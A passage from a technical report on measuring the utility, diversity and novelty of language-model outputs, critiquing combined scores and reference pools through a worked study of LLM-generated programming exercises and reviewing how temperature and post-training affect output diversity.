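Multiplying the two set averages instead gives 0.83 × 0.35 = 0.29. The extra 0.09 is credit for novelty that exists only in the broken exercise. In general,

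average of (u × n) = (average u) × (average n) + covariance of u and n

If more novel outputs fail more often, novelty and utility have a negative covariance, and multiplying their averages overstates what a user gets. This pattern is likely because an unusual exercise gives its author more chances to make a mistake. Readers can't correct for the overstatement if a paper reports only the averages.

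Multiplying the scores for each output works when people use outputs one at a time and utility has a true zero. But it ignores repetition, so six copies of C, the ghost's soup exercise, would score 0.60, three times the actual set's score. The result therefore needs a cluster count alongside it.

### Correctness first, novelty second

When judges decide both questions with yes or no, they can ask them in order. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, gave ten models a competition problem together with k of its n known human solutions, and asked for a different one. Three language models then judged the answer in stages. One of the three, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also among the ten under test, so it helped to judge its own answers. The stages were:

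1. Is the solution correct? All three judges must agree that it is, or the solution drops out.
2. Does it differ from the k solutions in the prompt? Two votes out of three are enough.
3. Does it also differ from the remaining n − k known solutions? Again the majority decides.

The judges need to be unanimous about correctness because a wrong solution is worthless. Novelty is more a matter of opinion, so requiring unanimity on it would throw out many good solutions. Checking correctness first also saves work, since nobody has to decide whether a wrong solution is original.

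The results are percentages. C is the share of all answers that are correct, N the share that are correct and differ from the solutions in the prompt, and N/C the share of correct answers that are novel. These are three of the ten models, all from 2024:

| Model | C | N | N/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 69.9% | 66.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 30.1% | 49.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 43.0% | 29.1% | 67.7% |

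GPT-4o and Yi-1.5-34B are almost level on N, but Yi-1.5-34B is far ahead on N/C because the denominator excludes its many wrong answers. N measures how many useful new solutions a user gets per attempt. N/C measures how often a model's correct solutions are new, and ranking models by it alone would favour one that is rarely right.

The share of novel solutions that also passed stage 3 needs even more care. Ye and colleagues report an average of about 95% and take this as a sign of originality beyond existing human solutions. But each of the 400 problems appeared once for every value of k from 1 to n, so in 400 of the 605 cases the prompt already contained every known solution. In those cases, stage 3 had nothing left to compare with, and every novel solution passed automatically.

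For the running example, suppose an exercise counts as novel if its distance to the nearest textbook exercise is at least 0.5. Only exercise C both works and is novel, so N is 1/6, or 17%, and N/C is 1/5, or 20%. If we skipped the first stage, exercise D would also count as novel, doubling the share to 33%. Like the product, these ratios don't detect repetition.

### Harmonic means

The harmonic mean of a quality score q and a novelty score n is

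harmonic mean = 2qn / (q + n)

A text with a quality of 0.9 and a novelty of 0.1 has an arithmetic mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of only 0.18. Unlike the product, the harmonic mean stays on the same scale as the scores it combines. Two scores of 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 0.5 and a product of 0.25.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) compute the harmonic mean for each output from a judge's quality rating, rescaled to 0–1, and the share of the text's n-grams that do not appear in the model's training data. They call the n-gram share "originality" and the harmonic mean "novelty", so a high "novelty" in their paper also implies that the text is good. In the running example, the average harmonic mean per output is 0.29. The harmonic mean of the two set averages is higher, at 0.49, because it again combines D's novelty with the other exercises' utility.

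Chen and colleagues take the harmonic mean of three set averages, for quality, diversity and novelty. Their method, SEPO, searches for ten system prompts that make a model behave in different ways, then picks one at random for each response. They compared it with five other methods, using three models on four tasks. They rescaled the judge's ratings (1 to 5) before combining them:

quality′ = (quality − 1) / (best quality − 1)

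diversity′ = diversity / (best diversity)

novelty′ = novelty / (best novelty)

"Best" means the highest score among the six methods for the same model and task.

The rescaling changes the winner in at least two of the twelve comparisons. The clearest case, Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, compares SEPO with verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several responses and their probabilities.

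| Score | Verbalized sampling | SEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–5) | 1.82 | 3.62 |
| Diversity (1–5) | 3.43 | 2.17 |
| Novelty (1–5) | 4.18 | 2.48 |
| Arithmetic mean, raw | **3.14** | 2.76 |
| Harmonic mean, raw | **2.78** | 2.63 |
| Arithmetic mean, rescaled | **0.766** | 0.725 |
| Harmonic mean, rescaled | 0.559 | **0.695** |

Verbalized sampling wins under three of the four rules, and SEPO wins under the fourth, which Chen and colleagues use for their ranking. I think their rule gives the right answer here, because they treat a quality of 3 as the minimum for a response that does the task, and verbalized sampling falls far short of it. A quality gate at 3 would also favour SEPO.

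The raw harmonic mean fails because the scale starts at 1 instead of 0. A generator with the worst possible quality score of 1 and perfect scores of 5 for the other two properties still gets 2.14. Subtracting 1 from the quality score first, as Chen and colleagues do, brings that down to 0. They don't subtract 1 from diversity or novelty, so the worst possible score for either one doesn't by itself bring the result to 0.

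Dividing each score by the best one causes a different problem, because the order of two generators can then depend on a third. Suppose P has a utility of 0.9 and a novelty of 0.2, and Q has 0.4 for both. After the division, the harmonic means are 0.67 for P and 0.62 for Q. If a third generator, R, is added with a utility of 0.1 and a novelty of 1.0, the best novelty rises from 0.4 to 1.0. The harmonic means become 0.33 for P, 0.42 for Q and 0.20 for R, so R reverses the order of P and Q even though it comes last. The product avoids this problem, because dividing every generator's novelty by the same number doesn't change the order of the products.

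A harmonic mean is suitable when all three properties are necessary and each score has a meaningful zero. The endpoints of the scale should be fixed in advance, not taken from the generators being compared.

The choice of reference corpus can also decide a combined score. Chen and colleagues measure novelty as the distance to the closest ordinary response of the same model, so the base model, used without any special method, has the lowest possible novelty by design. The judge gave it between 1.000 and 1.006 in all twelve comparisons. Even with perfect quality and diversity, its raw harmonic mean could not exceed 2.14. SEPO's rise in average novelty from 1.00 to 3.34 therefore shows a departure from the model's usual responses, not from any outside standard. Albalak and colleagues also measure novelty from a model's default responses, but they leave the default model's combined scores blank,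 which is clearer.

### Plotting a frontier

We can also compare generators without a formula. We plot each generator as a point whose coordinates are its utility, diversity and novelty, then discard every point that another one beats on all three. The remaining points form the *Pareto frontier*.

X and Y are both on the Pareto front, since each is better than the other on at least one measure. A third generator, Z, scores 0.45 on utility and 0.55 on both novelty and diversity. It is not on the front, because Y beats it on all three. Yet a ranking by product would put Z second, with 0.136 to X's 0.133, although nobody who can use Y has a reason to use Z.

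A frontier is most useful when generators have adjustable settings. Padmakumar and colleagues ran one model at *temperatures* from 0.5 to 2.0 (a higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely words more often) and plotted quality against originality at each. They added contour lines that connect points with the same harmonic mean of the two scores. A method that gives up quality for originality moves a generator along its curve, while a better method moves the whole curve outwards. You can't tell these cases apart by comparing two generators at one temperature each.

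The Pareto frontier is useful when users will weigh the properties differently, or when the question is whether a method improves a generator or only changes its settings. It doesn't produce a ranking. With three properties and many generators, most may end up on the frontier, and small differences due to noise can determine which ones do. A two-axis plot also can't show all three properties. Chen and colleagues use one plot for quality and diversity and another for quality and novelty, and a method can be on the frontier in one and well behind it in the other.

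### Filtering at rising thresholds

Albalak and colleagues combine the three properties into one score by filtering responses for quality and novelty, then measuring the diversity of those that remain. They keep a response if its quality exceeds the average of the model's default responses to the same prompt and its cosine distance to the nearest of 64 default responses is at least 0.2. They chose 0.2 because a model's responses to the same prompt usually have a cosine similarity above 0.8. They measure diversity by computing the Vendi Score or counting clusters.

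Any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so they also raise the novelty threshold t from 0 to 1 in a hundred steps, measure the survivors at each step and take the area under the resulting curve:

area = ∫ diversity(outputs with sufficient utility and novelty ≥ t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

In the running example, we can keep only the problems whose utility is at least some threshold, then count the clusters that remain. At a threshold of 0 there are three clusters. B drops out above 0 because it copies a textbook exercise, the doubling exercises drop out above 0.2, and C drops out above 0.6. The area under the curve of cluster count against threshold is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

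For cluster counts, as long as the clusters stay the same, the area equals the novelty of each cluster's most novel usable output, summed over the clusters. Here that is 0.2 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.8. The two extra copies of the doubling exercise and the textbook copy add nothing. Without the utility gate, D would add 0.9 and more than double the total. The area therefore suits someone who wants many different, new and usable exercises and has no particular novelty threshold in mind.

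Albalak and colleagues can also vary both thresholds at once, so that the curve becomes a surface and the area becomes a volume. The volume still depends on a choice about thresholds, although they call it a threshold-free summary. Two of the training methods they compare, DGRPO and DARLING, illustrate this. Both reward a model for quality, diversity and distance from its default responses, and they differ mainly in how they measure diversity. Each trained model wrote 64 responses to each of 100 prompts.

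| Measure | DGRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality (0–100) | 77.3 | 88.4 |
| Clusters, no filter | 33.4 | 28.1 |
| Clusters after filtering at the standard thresholds | 7.6 | 16.4 |
| Volume under the surface, clusters | 658 | 639 |

DGRPO has more clusters than DARLING before filtering. At the standard thresholds, DARLING has more than twice as many, because many of DGRPO's responses fall below the quality threshold. DGRPO's volume is still slightly higher. The volume gives a quality threshold of 10 out of 100 the same weight as a threshold of 90, so responses that no user would accept contribute over much of the range. Restricting the sweep to a stated range of thresholds that someone would actually use removes most of this effect. For programming exercises, where utility is yes or no, only the novelty threshold needs to vary.

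## A worked case with generated programming exercises

The quality of a combined score depends on the quality of its component scores. CreativeDC is a prompt that tells a language model to brainstorm before it writes an exercise, and it is a useful case to check. Nguyen and Singla introduced it in December 2025 and compared it with two simpler prompts on utility, diversity and novelty. A second version of the study, from 2026, added three human experts.

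### Three prompts

All three prompts contain the same task description. It names a theme and a concept, and asks for a Python exercise that needs only that concept, with a description, at least five tests and a solution. The plain prompt ("Base") has nothing else. The step-by-step prompt ("CoT", for chain of thought) begins with one extra sentence, "Think step by step to generate a problem." CreativeDC begins with two extra instructions:

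1. Think only about the theme, ignore the programming concept, and list unusual objects, scenarios or situations.
2. Pick one of these ideas and connect it with the concept. If that doesn't work, go back and pick another.

The model follows both instructions in one response, which ends with a single exercise. The instructions mirror the psychologist Joy Paul Guilford's distinction between divergent thinking, which produces many possibilities, and convergent thinking, which narrows them to one. Nguyen and Singla argue that a plain prompt leads the model to handle every constraint at once, which produces an average answer.

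For cooking and loops, the model's list of 15 ideas included a recipe book that erases itself unless the cook sings to it, and a stew that turns bitter unless someone stirs it at prime-numbered intervals. The model chose the stew. The student's program receives the cooking time in minutes, adds one unit of bitterness for every minute that is not a prime number, and returns the total. After ten minutes the bitterness is 6, from minutes 1, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10. As with the ghost that eats soup in exercise C, only the story is new. Without the stew, the task is to count the numbers from 1 to N that are not prime, which is a very ordinary exercise on loops.

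### The results of December 2025

Each of the 20 contexts paired one of four themes with one of five concepts. With each prompt, Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, wrote 100 exercises per context, for a total of 6,000. Distances came from a small embedding model in the same family. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged utility. It wrote a solution to each exercise, and that solution had to pass the tests. The model then decided whether the exercise was relevant and comprehensible.

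| Score | Base | CoT | CreativeDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity (share of distinct n-grams) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Semantic diversity (mean pairwise cosine distance) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Lexical novelty (share of n-grams that the reference pool lacks) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Semantic novelty (distance to the nearest exercise in the pool) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Utility | 93.0% | 91.4% | 90.9% |

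CreativeDC's lead on all four diversity and novelty scores is statistically significant. Telling the model to think step by step made almost no difference to diversity, so extra reasoning alone does not explain the gain.

CreativeDC has the lowest utility of the three, 2.1 points below the plain prompt. Nguyen and Singla call the utilities comparable because the differences are not significant at the 1% level. This argument is weak because a strict threshold also makes a real loss harder to detect. If the loss is real, it is small, at about two exercises in a hundred.

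In a second run, every prompt began with an instruction to play a randomly chosen character, such as a scientist who studies ageing. Personas raised semantic diversity to 0.49 for Base, 0.52 for CoT and 0.56 for CreativeDC. CreativeDC's lead over CoT shrank from 0.08 to 0.04, so personas and brainstorming seem to add some of the same variety. CreativeDC without a persona still scored higher than CoT with one.

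CreativeDC's Vendi Score was 24% higher than CoT's for sets of 10 exercises and 72% higher for sets of 100. Nguyen and Singla conclude that CreativeDC keeps adding distinct exercises at a faster rate than CoT as the set grows.

Part of this widening comes from how the Vendi Score is calculated. Suppose that any two CoT exercises had a similarity of exactly 0.54 and any two CreativeDC exercises a similarity of 0.46, the averages in the table. The Vendi Scores for sets of 10 would be 4.9 and 5.8, a gap of 19%. For sets of 100 they would be 16.1 and 23.3, a gap of 44%, even though neither prompt's exercises would have become more alike as the set grew. The measured gap grows faster than this, probably because CoT exercises also fall into groups of near-copies.

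**Differences between contexts.** The published table gives only averages over the 20 contexts, but we can use its standard errors to estimate roughly how much results vary between contexts. CoT's utility has a standard error of 1.24 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.5 points between contexts (1.24 × √20). This is much larger than the 2.1-point difference between the best and worst prompts. The significance tests compare prompts within each context, so an easy theme can't favour one of them. A teacher with a single theme can still expect a utility several points away from the average.

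### The reference pool

Semantic novelty shows the largest relative gain in the table, and it is also the score that depends most on a design choice, in this case the reference corpus. Nguyen and Singla compared each prompt's exercises with everything the other prompts had generated for the same context, not with published exercises. A CreativeDC exercise about cooking and loops is therefore compared with 200 others on the same topics, 100 from Base and 100 from CoT.

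They defend this pool as a strict test. The web contains little that resembles a given creative exercise, so an output would rarely have a close match there unless it were nearly plagiarised. A pool of exercises with the same theme, concept and generator contains many potential matches. They describe the resulting scores as a conservative lower bound on real-world novelty.

Although the pool is dense, the scores are not a lower bound on true novelty. An exercise can be far from everything generated with the other two prompts and still appear in a textbook, in which case its true novelty is 0.

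The bigger problem is that the test is stricter for Base and CoT than for CreativeDC. The Base and CoT prompts differ by one sentence and produce very similar exercises, so each has outputs from a near-identical prompt in its reference pool, while CreativeDC does not. To see how much this could matter, suppose the nearest exercise is 0.18 away when the pool contains such outputs and 0.30 away when it does not.

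| Prompts in the comparison | Base | CoT | CreativeDC | CreativeDC, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, CoT, CreativeDC | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.30 | – |
| Base, CreativeDC twice | 0.30 | – | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The first row nearly reproduces the published scores without any assumption about which exercises are original. In the second row, Base scores highest. The reversal would be less extreme in practice, because CreativeDC's exercises are more spread out and two runs of it would probably lie further apart than 0.18. But adding a second copy of a competitor should not change a novelty score.

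CreativeDC's pool is also less varied than its size suggests. Larger pools give smaller nearest-neighbour distances, which is why *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) uses pools of matching size to compare AI agents' texts with Reddit posts. Here all three pools contain 200 exercises, but CreativeDC's consists of two batches that are much the same, so it has fewer distinct exercises for another exercise to be close to.

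The novelty scores do show that CreativeDC's exercises differ from what the model usually writes, and its higher semantic diversity doesn't depend on any reference pool. But we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap between 0.30 and 0.18 would remain if the exercises from all three prompts were scored against the same references.

With a common fixed corpus, each prompt's score would depend only on its own exercises. Adding or dropping a competitor would leave it unchanged. Other work offers several models for this:

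- *LLM Review* (2026) uses the same nearest-neighbour formula for stories but compares every story with one fixed collection of texts.
- *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) measures the distance to the nearest document in the model's own training corpus.
- Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAFix*, a test of prompts for generating design ideas, compare all ideas with those from two neutral control prompts.

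*Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) treats the choice of reference as a parameter of the evaluation, which suggests reporting results for more than one. For exercises, one suitable reference would be a collection of published beginners' exercises on the same five concepts, which would be fixed and dense enough to meet Nguyen and Singla's objection to the web. Another would be an extra batch of 100 exercises per context, generated with the plain prompt and set aside. Scoring a new plain-prompt batch against this second reference would give a baseline for novelty, which any real gain has to exceed.

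A fixed corpus might narrow or widen CreativeDC's lead, but it would not settle how to treat the prime-number stew exercise, which may be worded unlike any textbook exercise and still have the same program as one of them.

### What the three experts found

Nguyen and colleagues published the second version in June 2026. Its automated evaluation omits the pool-based novelty score and focuses on effective diversity, for sets of 10 to 50 exercises. At K = 50, CreativeDC's Vendi Score was about 13 for all exercises and about 12 for the useful ones. Base and CoT each scored about 8 for the useful ones. CreativeDC's lead was significant at every set size, and Base and CoT did not differ significantly from each other.

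None of the three experts was an author. Each spent about four hours on the task, with one hour for solving and rating exercises, two for sorting exercises into clusters, and one for comparing pairs. They did not know which prompt had produced which exercise. All three worked on the concept "variables", each with a different theme. Base was left out because its automated results were so close to CoT's.

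At K = 50, the experts sorted CreativeDC's useful exercises into about 16 clusters on average, and CoT's into about 9. CoT's count showed signs of levelling off as K grew, while CreativeDC's kept rising.

Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the Vendi Score can substitute for expert judgement. The evidence is weak because two measures that each rank two prompts will agree half the time by chance. The figures of 12 and 16 also cover different exercises, since the Vendi Scores average over 20 contexts and the cluster counts over three.

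No two experts sorted the same exercises, so their agreement can't be calculated. One expert may split groups that another would merge, which makes the counts uncertain. The comparison between prompts is less affected, because each expert sorted exercises from both prompts and a habit of splitting finely raises both counts. A ratio of 16 to 9 is also too large for one odd decision to explain.

The experts grouped exercises by semantic similarity, so it is unclear whether two stories around the same calculation count as one exercise or two. Exercises on variables mostly need short calculations, so differences in story may account for many of the clusters. Both counts could be much lower if exercises were grouped by the question we asked about A1, A2 and A3, which was whether a student who has solved one has anything left to work out in the other.

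**Novelty.** Each of the three experts saw 20 pairs, one exercise from CoT and one from CreativeDC, and picked the more novel exercise in each pair. They picked CreativeDC's in 58 of the 60 comparisons (96.67%). The reported standard error of 2.32 points matches the usual formula for 60 independent judgements, but these are not independent because they come from three people and three contexts. Still, the preference does not depend on one expert, since each must have picked CreativeDC's exercise in at least 18 of 20 pairs.

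The win rate is the best evidence that CreativeDC's exercises seem more novel than CoT's, and it is independent of the reference pool. It does not show that the exercises are new compared with published ones. The experts' published reasons also concern the stories. One expert wrote that "trading recorded personal experiences as currency is definitely novel to me", which praises the setting and doesn't mention the programming.

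Each expert solved and rated three exercises from each prompt, nine per prompt in total. Nguyen and colleagues convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rating | CoT | CreativeDC |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Relevance to the theme | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Relevance to the concept | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Interestingness | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Difficulty | 0.17 | 0.17 |
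| Exercises solved | 89% | 100% |
| Minutes per exercise | 3.8 | 3.4 |

CreativeDC is ahead on all four utility ratings, the reverse of the LLM judge's ratings in December. Nine exercises per method are too few to support either ranking. CoT's mean and standard error for validity are consistent with seven valid exercises and two invalid ones, so the whole validity gap comes from two exercises. If the 18 exercises were split at random into two groups of nine, both invalid ones would land in CoT's group 24% of the time. It would also not be surprising for a generator that gets a quarter of its exercises wrong to produce nine valid ones out of nine.

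The gap in interestingness is more reliable, since it is larger than one step on the five-point scale and the standard errors are only 0.04. Difficulty was equal, which suggests that the odd stories did not make the exercises harder, but that result, too, covers only the simplest of the five concepts.

### What a repeat should change

A better reference corpus would not fix one flaw. The CreativeDC prompt includes a request for "unusual, surprising, unconventional, and diverse ideas", while the other two prompts contain no request for originality. The gain could come from that request alone, without the two phases. Carichon and colleagues gave 25 prompts to five models and found that short prompts telling the model to go beyond obvious answers tended to produce more novel ideas than prompts modelled on elaborate creativity methods. They measured novelty only with embeddings and did not check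 whether the ideas were useful, so the result may not carry over to exercises. A repeat of the CreativeDC experiment can test this explanation by adding a fourth prompt, the plain one plus a sentence requesting an unusual exercise. If that prompt matches CreativeDC, the brainstorming phase is unnecessary.

The repeat should also report how many exercises it discarded. Nguyen and Singla replaced every exercise whose solution failed its own tests, and unusual ideas may fail more often. If CreativeDC needed 130 attempts to produce 100 exercises and Base needed 110, CreativeDC's utility per attempt would be 70% instead of 91%, and Base's would be 85% instead of 93%. CreativeDC also uses tokens on a long list of unused ideas for each exercise. A fair comparison would give the baselines the same token budget, for instance by letting them write more exercises and keeping the most varied ones.

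Both versions use one generator and have no human baseline, so a reader can't tell whether 12 distinct exercises out of 50 is a good result. A later study by the same group, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026), covered hypotheses and short stories and collected 50 texts per task from people working without AI. Texts that Qwen3-235B wrote alone were much less diverse. In most settings where people worked with AI, a mixture of five models and many personas gave more diverse results than the single model. The study also used a larger embedding model and recruited crowd workers to rate usability and creativity. The equivalent baseline for exercises would be 50 written by teachers for each context and scored in the same way as the generated ones.

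To confirm a two-point gap in utility, experts would have to solve nearly 3,000 exercises per prompt, or about 170 hours of work at the speed of the first three. It makes more sense to have them check the LLM judge on a smaller sample that includes plenty of exercises the judge rejected.

Diversity and novelty need far fewer judgements, so the experts could cover all five concepts, with at least two experts sorting the same sets. They should judge the story and the program separately. If CreativeDC won 58 of 60 comparisons on its stories and 30 of 60 on its programs, a teacher could use it to make exercises livelier but should look elsewhere for new things to practise.

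## How the three measures trade off against each other

CreativeDC raised diversity and novelty, while utility was about two points lower, which may be noise. Other methods for producing more varied or novel outputs have clearer trade-offs. Published scores can exaggerate or hide these trade-offs, because the way some scores are calculated creates a trade-off by itself.

Suppose the generator of the six cooking exercises gets better at avoiding mistakes, and replaces D, the omelette exercise with the wrong tests, with a fourth version of the doubling exercise. Utility rises from 83% to 100%, and the number of clusters falls from four to three. The teacher loses nothing, because she still has three different usable exercises. Now suppose the generator also replaces C, the ghost's soup exercise, with another doubling exercise, because odd stories are easy to get wrong. The teacher now has only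 two different usable exercises. The total number of clusters falls in both cases, so we need to count only the usable clusters, which fall in number only when C is replaced.

### Temperature

The easiest way to get more varied outputs is to raise the temperature. A model writes text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so unlikely tokens become more common as T rises.

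Suppose a model makes 50 choices when it writes a program. At each one, it gives 90% probability to the usual token, 9% to an alternative that also works, and 1% to a token that breaks the program.

| Temperature | Usual token | Working alternative | Breaking token | Programs that work | Different working programs out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 99% | about 13 |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 61% | about 19 |
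| 2 | 70% | 22% | 7% | 2% | fewer than 1 |

At a temperature of 0.5, most of the programs are copies of one program. At a temperature of 2, all 32 differ, but almost none run.

Shypula and colleagues varied the temperature of three models from the Llama 3.1 family. The base model, which had only learned to continue text, looked the most diverse by embedding distance, although very few of its programs were valid. Effective diversity, which counts only distinct valid programs, was lower when the temperature was either too low or too high. An LLM judge that rated the similarity of pairs of programs did no better than embedding distance, since its ratings mostly followed the temperature.

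### Preference tuning

Developers train a base model further before they release it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example answers. In preference tuning, it learns to write answers that people prefer, either from pairs of better and worse answers or by reinforcement learning. Many researchers have reported that preference tuning makes outputs more alike.

Shypula and colleagues tested this on their 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task for each of three prompts (no examples, two examples, and two examples with reasoning). They used versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and compared only models of the same family and size under the same prompt. The results are effect sizes (Cohen's d), the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

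Preference-tuned models had much lower embedding diversity than base models (−2.29) but much higher effective diversity (+1.29). The comparison with SFT models explains how both can happen.

| Score | All programs | Valid programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | +0.97 | – |
| Distinct behaviour (effective diversity) | +0.77 | −1.31 |
| Embedding distance | −1.86 | −1.39 |
| Program structure | −1.30 | −0.32 |
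| Word sequences | −0.83 | −0.05 |

The preference-tuned models repeated the same behaviour across their valid programs more often than the SFT models did, but they wrote so many more valid programs that the number of distinct ones still rose. For example, out of 32 programs, an SFT model might write 18 valid ones, 14 of them distinct, while a preference-tuned model might write 28 valid ones, 17 of them distinct.

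Among valid programs, preference tuning barely reduced variety in structure and word sequences, so most of the variety it removed on those two measures came from programs that didn't work. It did reduce the variety of behaviour among valid programs.

The evidence is weaker for stories. On 100 writing prompts, preference-tuned models beat base models on quality (+2.18) and effective diversity (+1.53), although the judge found their stories much more alike (−4.58). The effective diversity formula for stories lets high quality make up for similarity, so a higher score may not help a reader who wants five different plots.

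Shypula and colleagues also report that small models, down to about 500 million parameters, are often the most efficient at producing unique programs. Their efficiency measure nearly guarantees this because it divides effective diversity, which cannot exceed 1, by the number of parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters could beat one with 500 million only if the smaller model's effective diversity were below 1/140.

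The Llama models date from 2023 and 2024. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, a newer 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published every stage of its training. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average embedding distance at each stage. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

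| Training | SFT | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think" (reasoning examples from two teacher models) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| "Instruct" (examples from many sources) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| "RL-Zero" (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The same sequence of methods reduced diversity at different stages depending on the examples, so preference tuning is not always the main cause. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that summarise news articles. After one kind of SFT, embedding diversity was 0.46, and five preference-tuning methods lowered it to between 0.21 and 0.41. After SFT on the target texts, diversity was already only 0.30, and none of the five methods changed it by more than 0.01.

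Karouzos and colleagues then separated the diversity lost with errors from the diversity lost among correct answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured diversity over all outputs and over only the correct ones. On MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, only 38% of the lost diversity was lost among correct answers, and the rest came from the loss of wrong answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about format, the share lost among correct answers was 83%. So the effect that Shypula and colleagues found also exists in a newer model, but its size depends heavily on the task.

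The value of the lost variety depends on whether the user can check answers. On school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), the base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the final Think model on 93%. Given sixteen attempts, every model found the right answer at least once for 94% to 97% of the problems. The extra reliability therefore mainly benefits users who don't have an answer key.

The clearest trade-off was in stories. An LLM judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the Vendi Score for 16 stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Nobody knows how much of the lost diversity was incoherent writing, since no program can check a story. The RL-Zero models kept all of the diversity but won only about half of the comparisons. Word-overlap scores would have missed the loss of diversity. Between the base model and Think, the expectation-adjusted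 distinct score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories used more varied words but were more similar in meaning.

Sacrificing utility doesn't necessarily restore diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, accuracy fell by 8% on IFEval and by 32% on a harder programming test, but diversity stayed almost the same on nearly every task.

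There is also evidence against the finding that tuning raises effective diversity. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) compares several studies of post-training and points out that they use "diversity" for different things. One of them, Sorensen et al. (2025), found that on tasks with many valid answers, instruction-tuned models covered fewer of those answers than base models did. Those tasks had a known range of valid answers, whereas almost any program that runs is valid in the open-ended programming tasks. A base model that seldom writes a working program therefore does badly there but may do well when valid answers are easy to produce, such as single words or names.

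### Random words and the geometry of relevance

In the Divergent Association Task, a psychological test of creativity, people name ten words that are as different from each other as possible. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) gave the test to a range of language models in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, collecting 500 responses per model at each of up to three temperatures. Each response's score is the average embedding distance between its first seven valid nouns, multiplied by 100. They call this novelty, but it compares words within one response, so it is diversity in this report's terms.

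No model family, at any temperature, beat a program that draws ten nouns at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database. Raising the temperature increased the scores of some families and lowered those of others. The test doesn't require the words to be useful, so it doesn't penalize random choice.

Their conditional version adds a *cue*, a noun to which all ten words must relate. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's words included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". They used 539 cues and scored appropriateness as the average similarity between the cue and the words. They excluded models whose words were not significantly closer to the cues than random nouns were, and ranked the rest by the distance between their words.

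Small, fast models generally ranked highest, and larger models chose words closer to the cue and to each other. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that training and alignment push large models towards safe, predictable words. The ranking also depends on the gate, which was so low that every model passed at every temperature and only the random nouns were excluded. After passing, a model gets no credit for staying close to the cue. With a stricter gate, the larger models might have ranked highest.

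Part of this trade-off is also geometry. Words that are all close to the same cue cannot be very far from each other. If seven words have an average cosine similarity of c to the cue, then

mean distance between the words ≤ (7/6) × (1 − c²)

The limit is 1.06 at c = 0.3 and 0.75 at c = 0.6, so a model that chooses more relevant words has a lower maximum diversity, however inventive it is. The same applies to exercises if we measure both their relevance to the theme and their diversity with embeddings. We can avoid most of this problem by asking a judge a yes-or-no question, such as whether an exercise is about cooking, because an exercise about a ghost's soup and one about an oven's temperature can both get a yes.

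### Do better models have all three?

Hou and colleagues tested 17 models on the eight tasks of CreativityPrism and correlated the models' scores on every pair of metrics. Quality metrics tended to correlate positively with each other, even across tasks, and so did diversity metrics. Novelty metrics often had weak or negative correlations, both with each other and with the other metrics. For example, the correlation between surprise in short stories and the originality of programs was −0.25. Hou and colleagues attribute this to novelty metrics comparing outputs against different references.

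Across the 17 models, the correlations between each model's average scores are 0.88 for quality and novelty, 0.83 for quality and diversity, and 0.78 for novelty and diversity. These are high partly because averaging over several tasks removes much of what is particular to one metric. The large commercial models and DeepSeek's models also lead the smaller open ones on all three averages, which by itself produces a high correlation. Among the ten open models alone, the correlations are 0.34, 0.32 and −0.07, in the same order.

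Quality and novelty scores agree partly because of how novelty is scored. In the mathematics task, a solution counts as novel only if it is correct, so a model that makes fewer mistakes gets a higher novelty score even if it doesn't produce any more ideas.

A stronger model can score higher than a weaker one on all three measures even if each model loses utility when we push it towards unusual outputs. So even a perfect positive correlation between novelty and utility across models would not show that a model can become more novel without losing utility. To measure any loss, we have to vary one model's temperature, prompt or training and keep everything else the same.

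When agents wrote machine-learning code for Kaggle competitions, an LLM judge rated the GPT-5 agent's solutions about twice as far from human work as those of gold medallists, but only 21% of the agent's runs reached medal level. Bhushan and colleagues conclude that agents can explore new approaches but cannot turn them into better results. Solutions from an agent using the smaller Qwen3-32B were about as novel as the gold medallists', and 11% of its runs reached medal level.

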